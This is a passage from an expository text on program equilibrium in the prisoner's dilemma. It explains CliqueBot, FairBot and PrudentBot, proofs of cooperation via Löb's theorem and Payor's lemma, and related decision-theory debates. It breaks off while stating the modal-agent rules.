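Tennenholtz applied this idea to computer programs in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program, and a computer runs both, giving each program access to the other's code. The programs then choose the players' acts. Tennenholtz drew on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

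In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe the game using three functions. Let *A* be Row's program and *B* be Column's.

- run(*A*, *B*) is the act that *A* returns when its input is the code of *B*.
- outcome(*A*, *B*) = (run(*A*, *B*), run(*B*, *A*)) is the pair of acts that results.
- U₁(*A*, *B*) = u₁(outcome(*A*, *B*)) is Row's payoff, where u₁ is Row's payoff function in the original game. Column's payoff U₂ is defined in the same way from u₂.

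The programs *A* and *B* are in program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program alone. That is, for every permitted program *X*,

U₁(*X*, *B*) ≤ U₁(*A*, *B*) and U₂(*A*, *X*) ≤ U₂(*A*, *B*).

This is just a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of acts.

The definition requires every run to end in an action. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts, and gives a very low payoff to anyone who submits a faulty program. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which each program halts against every member, including itself. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also considers treating a program that never halts as if it had defected.

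The simplest programs ignore their input. Barasz and colleagues call the one that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot. If Row submits CooperateBot and Column submits DefectBot, the outcome is (cooperate, defect), and the payoffs are 0 and 3. If these were the only programs available, the game would be the original prisoner's dilemma. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium because DefectBot defects against every program, so the best reply is to defect too. Allowing programs to read each other adds new equilibria but doesn't remove this one.

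Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that you can use ordinary game theory to analyse this setup from the position of the people who submit the programs. Neither person needs a new theory of rational choice. Column's program reads Row's program, so Row's program can affect what Column's does, and a follower of CDT takes that effect into account.

### CliqueBot

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Howard described the program in 1988 under the name MIRROR. R. Preston McAfee had independently reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz later used the same program to show that mutual cooperation can be a program equilibrium, and Barasz and colleagues named it CliqueBot.

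A program can check whether another program's text matches its own without storing a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard shows how with an algorithm in plain English, made up of a paragraph of instructions followed by the same paragraph in quotation marks. Someone following the instructions checks that the other text begins with the quoted paragraph and then repeats it in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes. Howard's version in BASIC takes 37 lines. Programmers call this technique quining, and it is unnecessary if the rules of the game give each program access to its own code.

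The table shows the payoffs for the three programs described so far, with Row's first.

| | Column: CooperateBot | Column: DefectBot | Column: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row: CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot and get 2 each. If Row switches to any other program, however sophisticated, Column's CliqueBot finds a different text and defects. Row then gets 0 if the new program cooperates (as CooperateBot does), 1 if it defects (as DefectBot does), and something in between if it randomises. All of these are worse than 2. The game is symmetric, so Column can't gain by switching either, and two CliqueBots are in program equilibrium.

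CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which makes the same comparison and cooperates too.

In the original game, defecting was better whatever the other player did. But among these three programs, DefectBot never does better than CliqueBot, and it does worse if the other player submits CliqueBot. If you think the other player will submit CliqueBot with probability *p* and DefectBot otherwise, you expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from submitting CliqueBot and 1 from submitting DefectBot. A follower of CDT would therefore submit CliqueBot even if there were only a small chance that the other player would do the same.

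Howard calculates the scores in a tournament with five copies of each of these two programs, where each copy plays every other copy once. A DefectBot gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 against each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 against each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13. A few programs of another kind would do badly in a large population of CliqueBots, because all the CliqueBots would defect against them.

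Howard replies to the objection that two identical programs are really a single player and so are not playing a game. He says two programs could differ in everything except the subroutine they use for the prisoner's dilemma, including the records they keep and the jobs they do, and still cooperate if those subroutines match. He adds that it would be easy to write two different programs that cooperate with each other but not with copies of themselves.

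He also compares CliqueBot to the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them behave altruistically towards others with that label. A mutant with the label but without the altruism could exploit the rest. This can't happen to CliqueBot, because its label is the code that determines how it acts.

### How a trivial rewrite prevents cooperation

CliqueBot is fragile because it requires an exact match. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, but Alice's version has an extra space in one line. Each program compares the two texts, finds a difference and defects, so Alice and Bob get 1 each instead of 2. Oesterheld gives another example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). One player writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and the other writes "if the two programs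 are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs defect against each other even though they appear to follow the same rule.

Alice and Bob are not in equilibrium here, since either could get 2 by submitting an exact copy of the other's program. To do that, each would need to know what the other would submit. They could agree on a text beforehand, but Oesterheld notes that this would be very difficult for people who write their programs independently, perhaps at different times. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the two charitable funds' software might also have to differ, because each fund needs code for its own causes.

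Howard's shared subroutine allows the programs to differ elsewhere, but the subroutines must match exactly. Each program could instead have a list of acceptable opponents. Barasz and colleagues find this inelegant because someone has to work out in advance which programs belong on the list. The program also can't cooperate with a suitable opponent that its author left out.

Van der Hoek and colleagues consider comparing what the programs do instead of how they are written, but no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. Even a perfect test would not help Alice and Bob because, as Filan observes of Oesterheld's example, the two programs behave differently. Each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's.

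### Running the opponent and copying its move

Players could instead submit a program that responds only to what the opponent's code does, not to how it is written. The obvious way is to run the opponent on one's own code and copy its move, so extra spaces in the opponent's code make no difference. This program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. It also defects against CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own.

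When both players submit it, the mutual simulation never ends, because each run starts another and waits for it to return an act. If the rules count a program that never halts as defecting, Alice and Bob get 1 each, the same as two DefectBots.

This computation has the same circularity as "I will if you will", because neither program has code that would produce a first answer. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses programs that avoid this problem by occasionally cooperating without running the opponent, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. FairBot searches for a proof instead of simulating its opponent.

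### Commitment compared with functional decision theory

Two CliqueBots cooperate, and so do two twins who follow functional decision theory (FDT), but for different reasons. As Filan notes, CliqueBot does not calculate expected utility and simply follows a rule that its author wrote into it. A person did the deliberating earlier, when choosing which program to submit, and causal decision theory was enough for that choice. Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that this approach sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should reason, which FDT tries to answer. An FDT twin has not bound herself and could still defect, but she concludes that she should cooperate.

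The two approaches can also recommend different acts. Suppose someone made an exact copy of you last week, and you will play against it tomorrow. You can bind yourself tonight to cooperate, but the copy will not find out. Commitment helps a follower of CDT only if someone can still respond to it, and the copy can't, so CDT gives you no reason to bind yourself. FDT recommends cooperating anyway, because the copy runs the same decision procedure as you.

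In other cases, FDT recommends the act that a follower of CDT would have liked to commit to. In a common version of Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is extremely good at reading faces will take her to town only if he believes she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once she is in town, paying gets her nothing more. A follower of CDT who can't bind herself would not pay, so the driver sees this and leaves her behind, though she would gladly have signed an enforceable contract. A follower of FDT would pay even without a contract, so the driver takes her to town.

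Some writers therefore suggest that FDT is better understood as a theory of commitment than as a theory of rational choice. Both sides accept that the hitchhiker would benefit from binding herself before the driver arrives, as would someone who could bind himself in advance not to pay a blackmailer. These writers propose making one general resolution now, to do in any situation what you would have wanted to commit yourself to doing. Someone who keeps this resolution will act much as FDT recommends, paying the driver and leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box.

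This interpretation avoids some of the stranger claims associated with FDT. The hitchhiker can agree with CDT that paying now doesn't affect what the driver did earlier and isn't the best act available to her in town, and still pay out of loyalty to her earlier resolution. The interpretation also makes the Bomb case easier to understand, because an agent who takes the box with the bomb is keeping a resolution that was a good bet when she made it but turned out terribly. Whether anyone could keep such a resolution is a question for psychology, though people do keep smaller ones, such as a decision in the evening to get up early.

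Defenders of FDT can reply that their theory doesn't require an earlier commitment. Committing yourself, in the usual sense, means doing something at a particular time that restricts your later options. Twins who first hear about the game in their separate rooms have had no chance to do that, yet FDT still recommends that they cooperate. The resolution can cover them only if it includes commitments they never made but would have wanted to make. Anyone who accepts it then has to explain why an agent should honour a commitment it never made, which is very close to the question FDT was meant to answer.

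The new interpretation also doesn't explain how to tell how much another person's act depends on your decision procedure, and proponents of the commitment view accept that they still need to explain this. A player who submits a program avoids the problem, because the other program's code determines how it responds to hers.

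## FairBot and the proof that two FairBots cooperate

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which lets it avoid both CliqueBot's fragility and the endless loop that occurs when two programs run each other. Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers never met and used different programming languages. The proof that they cooperate takes five lines, but it relies on a surprising theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

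### The program and its reference to itself

In pseudocode, FairBot is:

```
FairBot(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that run(X, FairBot) = cooperate:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return defect
```

Here X is the opponent's code, and run(X, FairBot) is, as before, the act that X returns against FairBot. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The same rule can be stated as a formula:

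run(FairBot, *X*) = cooperate ↔ □(run(*X*, FairBot) = cooperate)

The double arrow means "if and only if", and the box means "PA proves that".

FairBot's code has to mention itself, and it can do this by quining, the technique Howard's program used to rebuild its own text. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can be written to carry out any computation on its own text. The diagonal lemma is the matching result for sentences. For any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property.

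No computer could run FairBot exactly as written, because there are infinitely many possible proofs and a search that finds nothing would never end. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), a shorter account of the work in the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, assumes that the program can consult an oracle that determines whether a proof exists. A real program would have to stop searching at some maximum proof length, but two such programs also cooperate if the maximum is high enough.

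### What Peano arithmetic can prove about proofs

The axioms of PA cover zero, counting up by one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. They are enough for reasoning about programs, because a program's text can be encoded as a Gödel number and each step of running it as a calculation with numbers. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) points out that the programs can be in any language.

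A proof is also a text, so it has a number, and PA can express claims about its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) separates two statements that are easy to confuse. "PA ⊢ φ" is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that a finite proof of the sentence φ exists. "□φ" is a sentence of arithmetic meaning that some number encodes a proof of φ, so it can appear as a line in a PA proof.

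Reasoning with the box takes three rules:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves φ, then PA also proves □φ. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and PA can carry it out.
- **Distribution:** PA proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. Someone who has a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ can join them to get a proof of ψ.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves that if □φ, then □□φ. This is the first rule again, but stated and proved within PA.

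The three rules don't include □φ → φ, which says that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true, but PA doesn't prove every sentence of the form □φ → φ. When φ is "0 = 1", the sentence amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove that claim unless PA is inconsistent.

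### Löb's theorem

Löb found exactly which sentences of this form PA does prove:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, PA proves φ whenever it proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1".

The theorem is surprising because its premise seems to give no evidence for φ. If you know that your doctor is always right, you know that you are healthy if your doctor says so, but this gives you no reason to think you are healthy until the doctor has spoken. In PA, however, proving the corresponding conditional, "if PA proves φ, then φ", is enough to prove φ.

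Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is unprovable, and had shown that it is unprovable but true. Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to the claim that it *is* provable can be proved. Such a sentence could apparently be true and provable, or false and unprovable, without contradiction. But PA proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the sentence.

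The programmer Vladimir Slepnev posed a version of Henkin's question as a puzzle in the blog post *AI cooperation in practice*. A program has access to its own source code and checks every proof up to some enormous length. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise it returns 0. Slepnev adapted the proof of Löb's theorem to proofs of limited length to argue that the program returns 1, although it might seem that either answer would fit.

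To prove Löb's theorem, assume that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence *L* that means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of the following lines:

1. *L* ↔ (□*L* → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □*L* → (□□*L* → □φ), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □*L* → □□*L*, by internal necessitation.
4. □*L* → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □*L* → φ, from line 4 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
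6. *L*, because line 5 is what *L* means, according to line 1.
7. □*L*, from line 6 by necessitation.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The argument resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ", where similar reasoning seems to prove any φ, including "0 = 1". Löb's sentence is about proof instead of truth, so line 5 needs the assumption that PA proves □φ → φ, and the argument works only for those φ for which this holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, FairBot's code supplies that assumption.

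### The proof for two FairBots

Suppose that Alice and Bob each submit a FairBot, and that they wrote their programs separately. Let *A* be the sentence "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's" and *B* the sentence "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's". Alice's program cooperates if PA proves *B*, and Bob's cooperates if PA proves *A*. Anyone can read this off the code, and PA can prove it. The proof, as Barasz and colleagues give it, has five lines, in which ∧ means "and":

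1. (□*A* → *B*) ∧ (□*B* → *A*). This is what the two programs' code does.
2. (□*A* ∧ □*B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*). If both sentences are provable, line 1 makes both true.
3. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (□*A* ∧ □*B*). A proof that both cooperate can easily be turned into a proof that either one does.
4. □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. *A* ∧ *B*. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

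Since PA proves *A* ∧ *B*, it proves both *A* and *B*. Alice's program finds a proof of *B* and cooperates. Bob's program finds a proof of *A* and also cooperates. Alice and Bob get 2 each.

If the two programs are exact copies, the argument is even shorter. The sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is provable. This makes it a Henkin sentence, so it follows directly from Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues call this a tidy accident and prefer the longer proof because it shows that the programs don't have to be identical to cooperate.

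Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Slepnev. In a harder sequel to the puzzle above, he considered two programs that each look for a proof that both return the same value. He wanted to formalise a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested, which was roughly to cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Slepnev posted his proof after four days of studying the logic and warned that it was probably wrong or incomplete. By 2012 he was drafting a paper, part of which he posted as *Loebian cooperation version 2*. Barasz and colleagues worked on the subject at a workshop in April 2013, and their 2014 paper reproduces Slepnev's proof, with his permission, for the simpler program they named FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result for programs with limited proof searches in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every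 step of a proof.

### Why the search succeeds

Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked about a hundred computer science graduate students and faculty what a FairBot with a limited proof search would do against itself. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent guessed that the search would reach its limit without finding a proof, and the program would defect. Their most common reason was that a proof of cooperation would have to show that the program proves that the program proves, and so on, which no finite proof could do.

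That objection is right about programs that simulate each other, but FairBot searches through possible proofs and checks whether each one is valid. Validity doesn't depend on what any program has done so far, so FairBot doesn't have to wait for its opponent to act. The proof it finds uses facts about what the two programs' code would do if a proof existed, without tracing their runs. The sentence *L* in Löb's theorem condenses the apparently endless series of proofs about proofs into a single statement that refers to itself.

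Neither program cooperates on trust. Alice's program returns "cooperate" only once it has a proof of *B*. The proof's only premises about the players are two conditional statements that can be read from the code, so it doesn't assume *B* or that Alice's program cooperates.

Mutual defection is also ruled out, though this is less obvious. It would require that there be no proof of *A* ∧ *B*, and the five lines above show that there is one. Two people who promise "I will if you will" can both keep their word by doing nothing, and two FairBots that defected because neither had found a proof would likewise seem to have followed their rules. But a FairBot responds to whether a proof exists, and the players can't change that by acting differently. Barasz and colleagues connect this to a general result in the logic of provability. If a condition defines a sentence and mentions that sentence only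 inside boxes, any two sentences that meet the condition are provably equivalent. The rules of two FairBots therefore allow only one outcome.

Two FairBots cooperate rather than defect because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two of these programs defect against each other if their searches are long enough, because the same reasoning from Löb's theorem now gives each a proof that the other defects. This happens even though the program never exploits anyone and seems more generous than FairBot.

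Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations could use this. Suppose that two institutions have each adopted a firm policy of cooperating once they know the other will, and have thoroughly inspected each other. They could then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Each would read it, conclude that the other would cooperate, and so cooperate. The statement would only trigger policies that were already in place, and nobody could enforce it as a contract. However, the circular argument in Löb's theorem is valid because of exact rules about proofs, which staff don't follow when they read a document and form an opinion. Barasz and colleagues say that applying their results to governments and corporations would not be straightforward.

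### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

If its proof system, PA, is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, as CliqueBot is, and never gets 0. This is because FairBot cooperates *only if* PA proves that its opponent cooperates, in which case the opponent does cooperate. The proof that two FairBots cooperate didn't use this half of the rule, since it needed only the fact that each cooperates *if* it has a proof.

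It also follows that two FairBots are in program equilibrium. Suppose Bob submits FairBot and Alice considers switching from FairBot to another program. If her new program cooperates with Bob's, she gets at most 2. If it defects, Bob's program defects too, and she gets 1. Neither is better than the 2 she already gets.

FairBot can be exploited even if its proof system is consistent. An example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but PA can't disprove it, so the extended system is also consistent. Suppose a FairBot using this system plays against a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. The opponent always defects, because PA doesn't prove this. But the extended system proves that the opponent cooperates, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including 0 = 1. FairBot therefore cooperates and gets 0.

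The table gives FairBot's results, with its own payoff first.

| Opponent | FairBot's act | Opponent's act | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | Defect | Defect | 1, 1 |
| FairBot, in any language | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2, 2 |

FairBot finds the very short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too. It gets 2, though it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as FairBot's main fault, and they designed PrudentBot to correct it. CliqueBot defects against FairBot because FairBot's text differs from its own. There is then no proof of cooperation for FairBot to find, so it defects too.

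FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that it does. Such a proof would have to show that PA doesn't prove the false statement "DefectBot cooperates", which would imply that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but if we add that consistency as an axiom, the resulting system can prove that FairBot defects.

A reader of *AI cooperation in practice* thought that Slepnev's program would wrongly cooperate with an opponent that always defects. The program cooperates if it finds a proof that both players return the same act. The reader argued that it is easy to prove that the program defects against this opponent, which would prove that the two acts match. The program would then cooperate, and the acts would not match. Slepnev replied that the easy proof assumes that the program's proof checker is correct. People outside the program can assume this, but the program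 can't prove it, so it never finds that proof.

### Other languages and other proof systems

Alice's and Bob's CliqueBots failed to cooperate because their code differed by a single space, but their FairBots would cooperate even if every line differed. The proof used only the two conditionals in its first line, which hold for any code that carries out FairBot's rule. Alice can write in Python and Bob in BASIC, and they can turn programs into numbers in different ways. LaVictoire and colleagues stress that the programmers need no prior agreement.

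Alice and Bob cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that PA can, and PA can verify this. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, then both systems prove it too, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that both cooperate.

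Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs can cooperate even if their two proof systems contradict each other. One system can include the axiom that PA is consistent and the other the axiom that it is inconsistent, because the proof the programs need uses only what the systems share. The false axiom doesn't prevent cooperation in this match, but it leaves the program that uses it open to the kind of exploitation described above.

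This tolerance has limits. The blog post *Comparing Payor & Löb* warns that cooperation based on Löb's theorem can depend heavily on how strong each player's proof system is, especially if the players search more generally for the act with the best provable consequences. It seems wrong that a difference in strength can decide whether the players cooperate when everyone is confident that both systems are sound.

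### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem gives a valid proof of cooperation, but not a very enlightening one. The sentence *L* has no obvious connection with the players, and it is hard to imagine being a FairBot and reasoning in that way. Critch and colleagues conjectured that a more illuminating proof existed. One soon appeared, though for players with a slightly different rule. It uses a lemma by James Payor, which Andrew Critch presented in the forum post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*:

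If PA ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA ⊢ *x*.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it by letting *x* mean "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls a group trustworthy if □*x* → *x* is true of it, so that a proof that everyone will cooperate guarantees that everyone does. The lemma's premise is then that the group will cooperate if it can prove that it is trustworthy. The proof has six lines:

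1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is a truth of elementary logic.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). If the group provably cooperates, it is provably trustworthy. This follows from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. If the group is provably trustworthy, it cooperates. This is the premise.
4. □*x* → *x*. The group is trustworthy, from lines 2 and 3.
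5. □(□*x* → *x*). The group is provably trustworthy, from line 4 by necessitation.
6. *x*. The group cooperates, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch counts about six lines of logic in this proof, compared with about eighteen in one that must first prove Löb's theorem. The shorter proof does not need a self-referential sentence or internal necessitation.

Payor's proof is simpler because it starts from a stronger premise. Löb's theorem needs only □*x* → *x*, which Payor's proof derives from its own premise at line 4. The lemma therefore applies to a group of players only if they follow a suitable rule. Suppose each member cooperates whenever it can prove that the group is trustworthy. Then if the group is provably trustworthy, all of them cooperate. This conditional is the lemma's premise, so they do all cooperate, whatever the size of the group.

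Payor's idea for two players was to have each one examine the other's reasoning, while assuming that whenever the other checks whether it cooperates, the answer is yes. This stops the endless series of players thinking about each other after one round. Alice's program now cooperates if and only if PA proves □*A* → *B*, meaning that if her program provably cooperates, Bob's cooperates. Bob's program cooperates if and only if PA proves □*B* → *A*. The proof that they cooperate is very short:

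1. □*A* → □(□*B* → *A*). If *A* is provable, so is any conditional that ends in *A*.
2. □*A* → *B*. The right-hand side of line 1 is Bob's condition for cooperating.
3. □(□*A* → *B*), from line 2 by necessitation.
4. *A*, because line 3 is Alice's condition for cooperating.

Swapping the two players in the argument gives *B*. In Alice's place, you could reason the same way. You suppose that you will cooperate and that Bob can prove it. His program would then cooperate, which is all you wanted to know, so you cooperate.

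A reader of Critch's first post noticed that, in logic, a rule of the form "if □*A*, then *B*" counts as true whenever □*A* is false. If Alice's program could prove that there is no proof of *A*, it would meet its own condition and cooperate with anyone, including DefectBot. But PA can never prove this. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that some sentence is unprovable would also prove that PA is consistent.

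Another comment on the post shows directly that Alice's program is unexploitable. Suppose it cooperates, so that □*A* → *B* is provable. PA can verify that this proof exists, so *A* is provable, and by internal necessitation so is □*A*. Combining □*A* with □*A* → *B* gives a proof of *B*, so Alice's program cooperates only when FairBot would. If PA is sound, it also follows that Bob's program cooperates.

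### Is there only one FairBot?

Payor's and Slepnev's programs both act exactly as FairBot does. The blog post *Is there only one FairBot?* compares the three definitions. Critch and colleagues define a fourth program, which looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. In the table, *A* means that the program cooperates and *B* means that its opponent does.

| Whose definition | The program cooperates if and only if PA proves |
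|---|---|
| Barasz and colleagues | *B* |
| Slepnev | *A* ↔ *B* |
| Payor | □*A* → *B* |
| Critch and colleagues, without their limit on proof length | *A* → *B* |

We can show that one of these programs is equivalent to FairBot by substituting FairBot's condition, □*B*, for *A* and checking that PA proves the result. Slepnev's definition becomes □*B* ↔ □(□*B* ↔ *B*). If PA proves *B*, it also proves □*B*, and therefore □*B* ↔ *B*. Conversely, if PA proves □*B* ↔ *B*, it proves □*B* → *B*, and therefore *B* by Löb's theorem. PA can carry out both halves of this argument. Since a condition of this kind has only one solution, *A* must be equivalent to □*B*. The same method works for the other two definitions.

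Payor's lemma lets players who follow Payor's rule prove, without Löb's theorem, that they will cooperate, but showing that FairBot's rule always gives the same result requires the theorem. Payor's follow-up post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, gives five related constructions and includes a later note that they may be closer to simply using Löb's theorem than he first thought.

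The lemma may still be useful where Löb's theorem fails. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* explains that the lemma's proof uses only necessitation and distribution, so the lemma holds in every logic that has those two rules, whatever the box means. Löb's theorem fails in some theories of players who assign probabilities to statements they can't yet prove. You can be nearly certain that your opinion of a claim is accurate while thinking the claim very unlikely. *Comparing Payor & Löb* therefore describes Payor's approach as more promising for players who are uncertain about each other, but does not yet give a general decision rule based on it.

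The post that compares the definitions raises the question of whether every unexploitable program that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot, at least among programs that consider only how the opponent acts towards them. A commenter answers that this is true if the program's condition contains no box (□, "PA proves that") inside another box, and false otherwise. The counterexample cooperates if and only if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, or *A* ↔ □□*B*. Two copies of this program cooperate by Löb's theorem. If PA is sound, the program is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only when *B* is provable and therefore true.

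The counterexample differs from FairBot in what others can prove about it. Adding the axiom that PA is consistent is enough to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It isn't enough for the counterexample, because that proof also requires showing that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot looks for a proof, using only PA and the added axiom, that the other program defects against DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and defects against the counterexample, although both programs would defect against DefectBot.

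## PrudentBot and the limits of proof-based players

FairBot's main fault is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues developed PrudentBot, which defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

### Should a player exploit CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues suggest that FairBot's generosity may look like a virtue because it is too tempting to think of programs as people. In their deliberately silly example, you have a cold and must decide whether to go out. You would rather stay at home and infect nobody. The virus has a "choice" too, because it could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak. Cold viruses hardly ever do this. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma between you and a virus that always cooperates, and cooperating in return would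 mean going out and infecting your friends.

Patrick LaVictoire, who announced Barasz and colleagues' paper on a forum, made the same point. He argued that any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions can count as a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and that you don't want your program to make concessions to a rock because the rock didn't fall on it.

The paper notes two limits to this argument in a footnote. If a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, you might well negotiate with it. And if you cared about viruses roughly as much as you care about your friends' health, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The second limit probably explains much of the discomfort people feel about exploiting a trusting opponent, since they usually care what happens to trusting people.

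A stronger objection is that other players may respond to how you treat CooperateBot. One commenter on the announcement imagined two programs, BabyBear and MamaBear, where MamaBear cooperates with you if and only if you cooperate with BabyBear. Suppose BabyBear always cooperates. If you exploit it, you get 3 points from BabyBear and at most 1 from MamaBear. If you cooperate with both, you get 2 from each. Exploiting BabyBear therefore raises your expected score only if you expect to meet more BabyBears than MamaBears.

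Another commenter proposed a ladder of such programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot. Level 1 runs its opponent against level 0 and copies the opponent's move, level 2 does the same with level 1, and so on. FairBot cooperates with every level and gets 2 each time. An unexploitable program that defects against level 0 gets 3 there, but level 1 then defects against it. The program must therefore defect against level 1 too, and level 2 copies that move. This continues up the ladder, so the program gets 1 at every level above 0. Over levels 0, 1 and 2, it scores a total of 5 and FairBot scores 6.

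LaVictoire accepted the example, but it did not change his view. Unless he expected the higher levels to be more common than CooperateBots, which he thinks occur naturally, he was content to defect against all of them. Whether this is a good policy depends on which opponents a player will meet. It seems a good one against viruses and rocks but a worse one against people, who often judge others by how they treat the defenceless.

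### PrudentBot's two checks

PrudentBot adds a second condition to FairBot's rule:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves that run(X, PrudentBot) = cooperate
       and PA+1 proves that run(X, DefectBot) = defect:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return defect
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. The first check is the same as FairBot's, so PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. CooperateBot fails the second check because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

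The second check needs the stronger system because PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, while PA+1 can. For the same reason, as Oesterheld notes, PA can't prove that PrudentBot ever defects. If both of PrudentBot's checks used PA, FairBot would fail the second one, and so would another PrudentBot. (Programs with a limited search have a further difficulty, since it takes a long proof to show that a long search will fail.)

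This makes PrudentBot more sensitive than FairBot to the choice of proof system. Two PrudentBots with theories of different strength cooperate if and only if the system each uses for its second check can prove the consistency of the system the other uses for its first. A PrudentBot that uses PA and PA+1 therefore defects against one that uses PA+1 and PA+2. LaVictoire gave this condition in the forum discussion, correcting his earlier claim that such PrudentBots would cooperate. He proposed keeping PA for the first check and using a much stronger system, such as PA+100, for the second. That version cooperates with more opponents and is no easier to exploit.

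PrudentBot also defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot even occasionally, such as a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what its opponent does against it. Oesterheld relaxes the second check so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the relaxed PrudentBot and the occasional cooperator cooperate with each other.

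### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, programs whose action depends only on whether certain statements about the opponent's behaviour are provable. A modal agent of rank 0 uses only statements about how the opponent acts towards the agent itself. An agent of rank 1 can also use statements about how the opponent acts towards agents of rank 0, and so on for higher ranks. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it checks how the opponent acts towards DefectBot.

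Let *A* mean that the program cooperates, *B* that its opponent cooperates with it, and *T* that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The two rules are then:

FairBot: *A* ↔ □*B*

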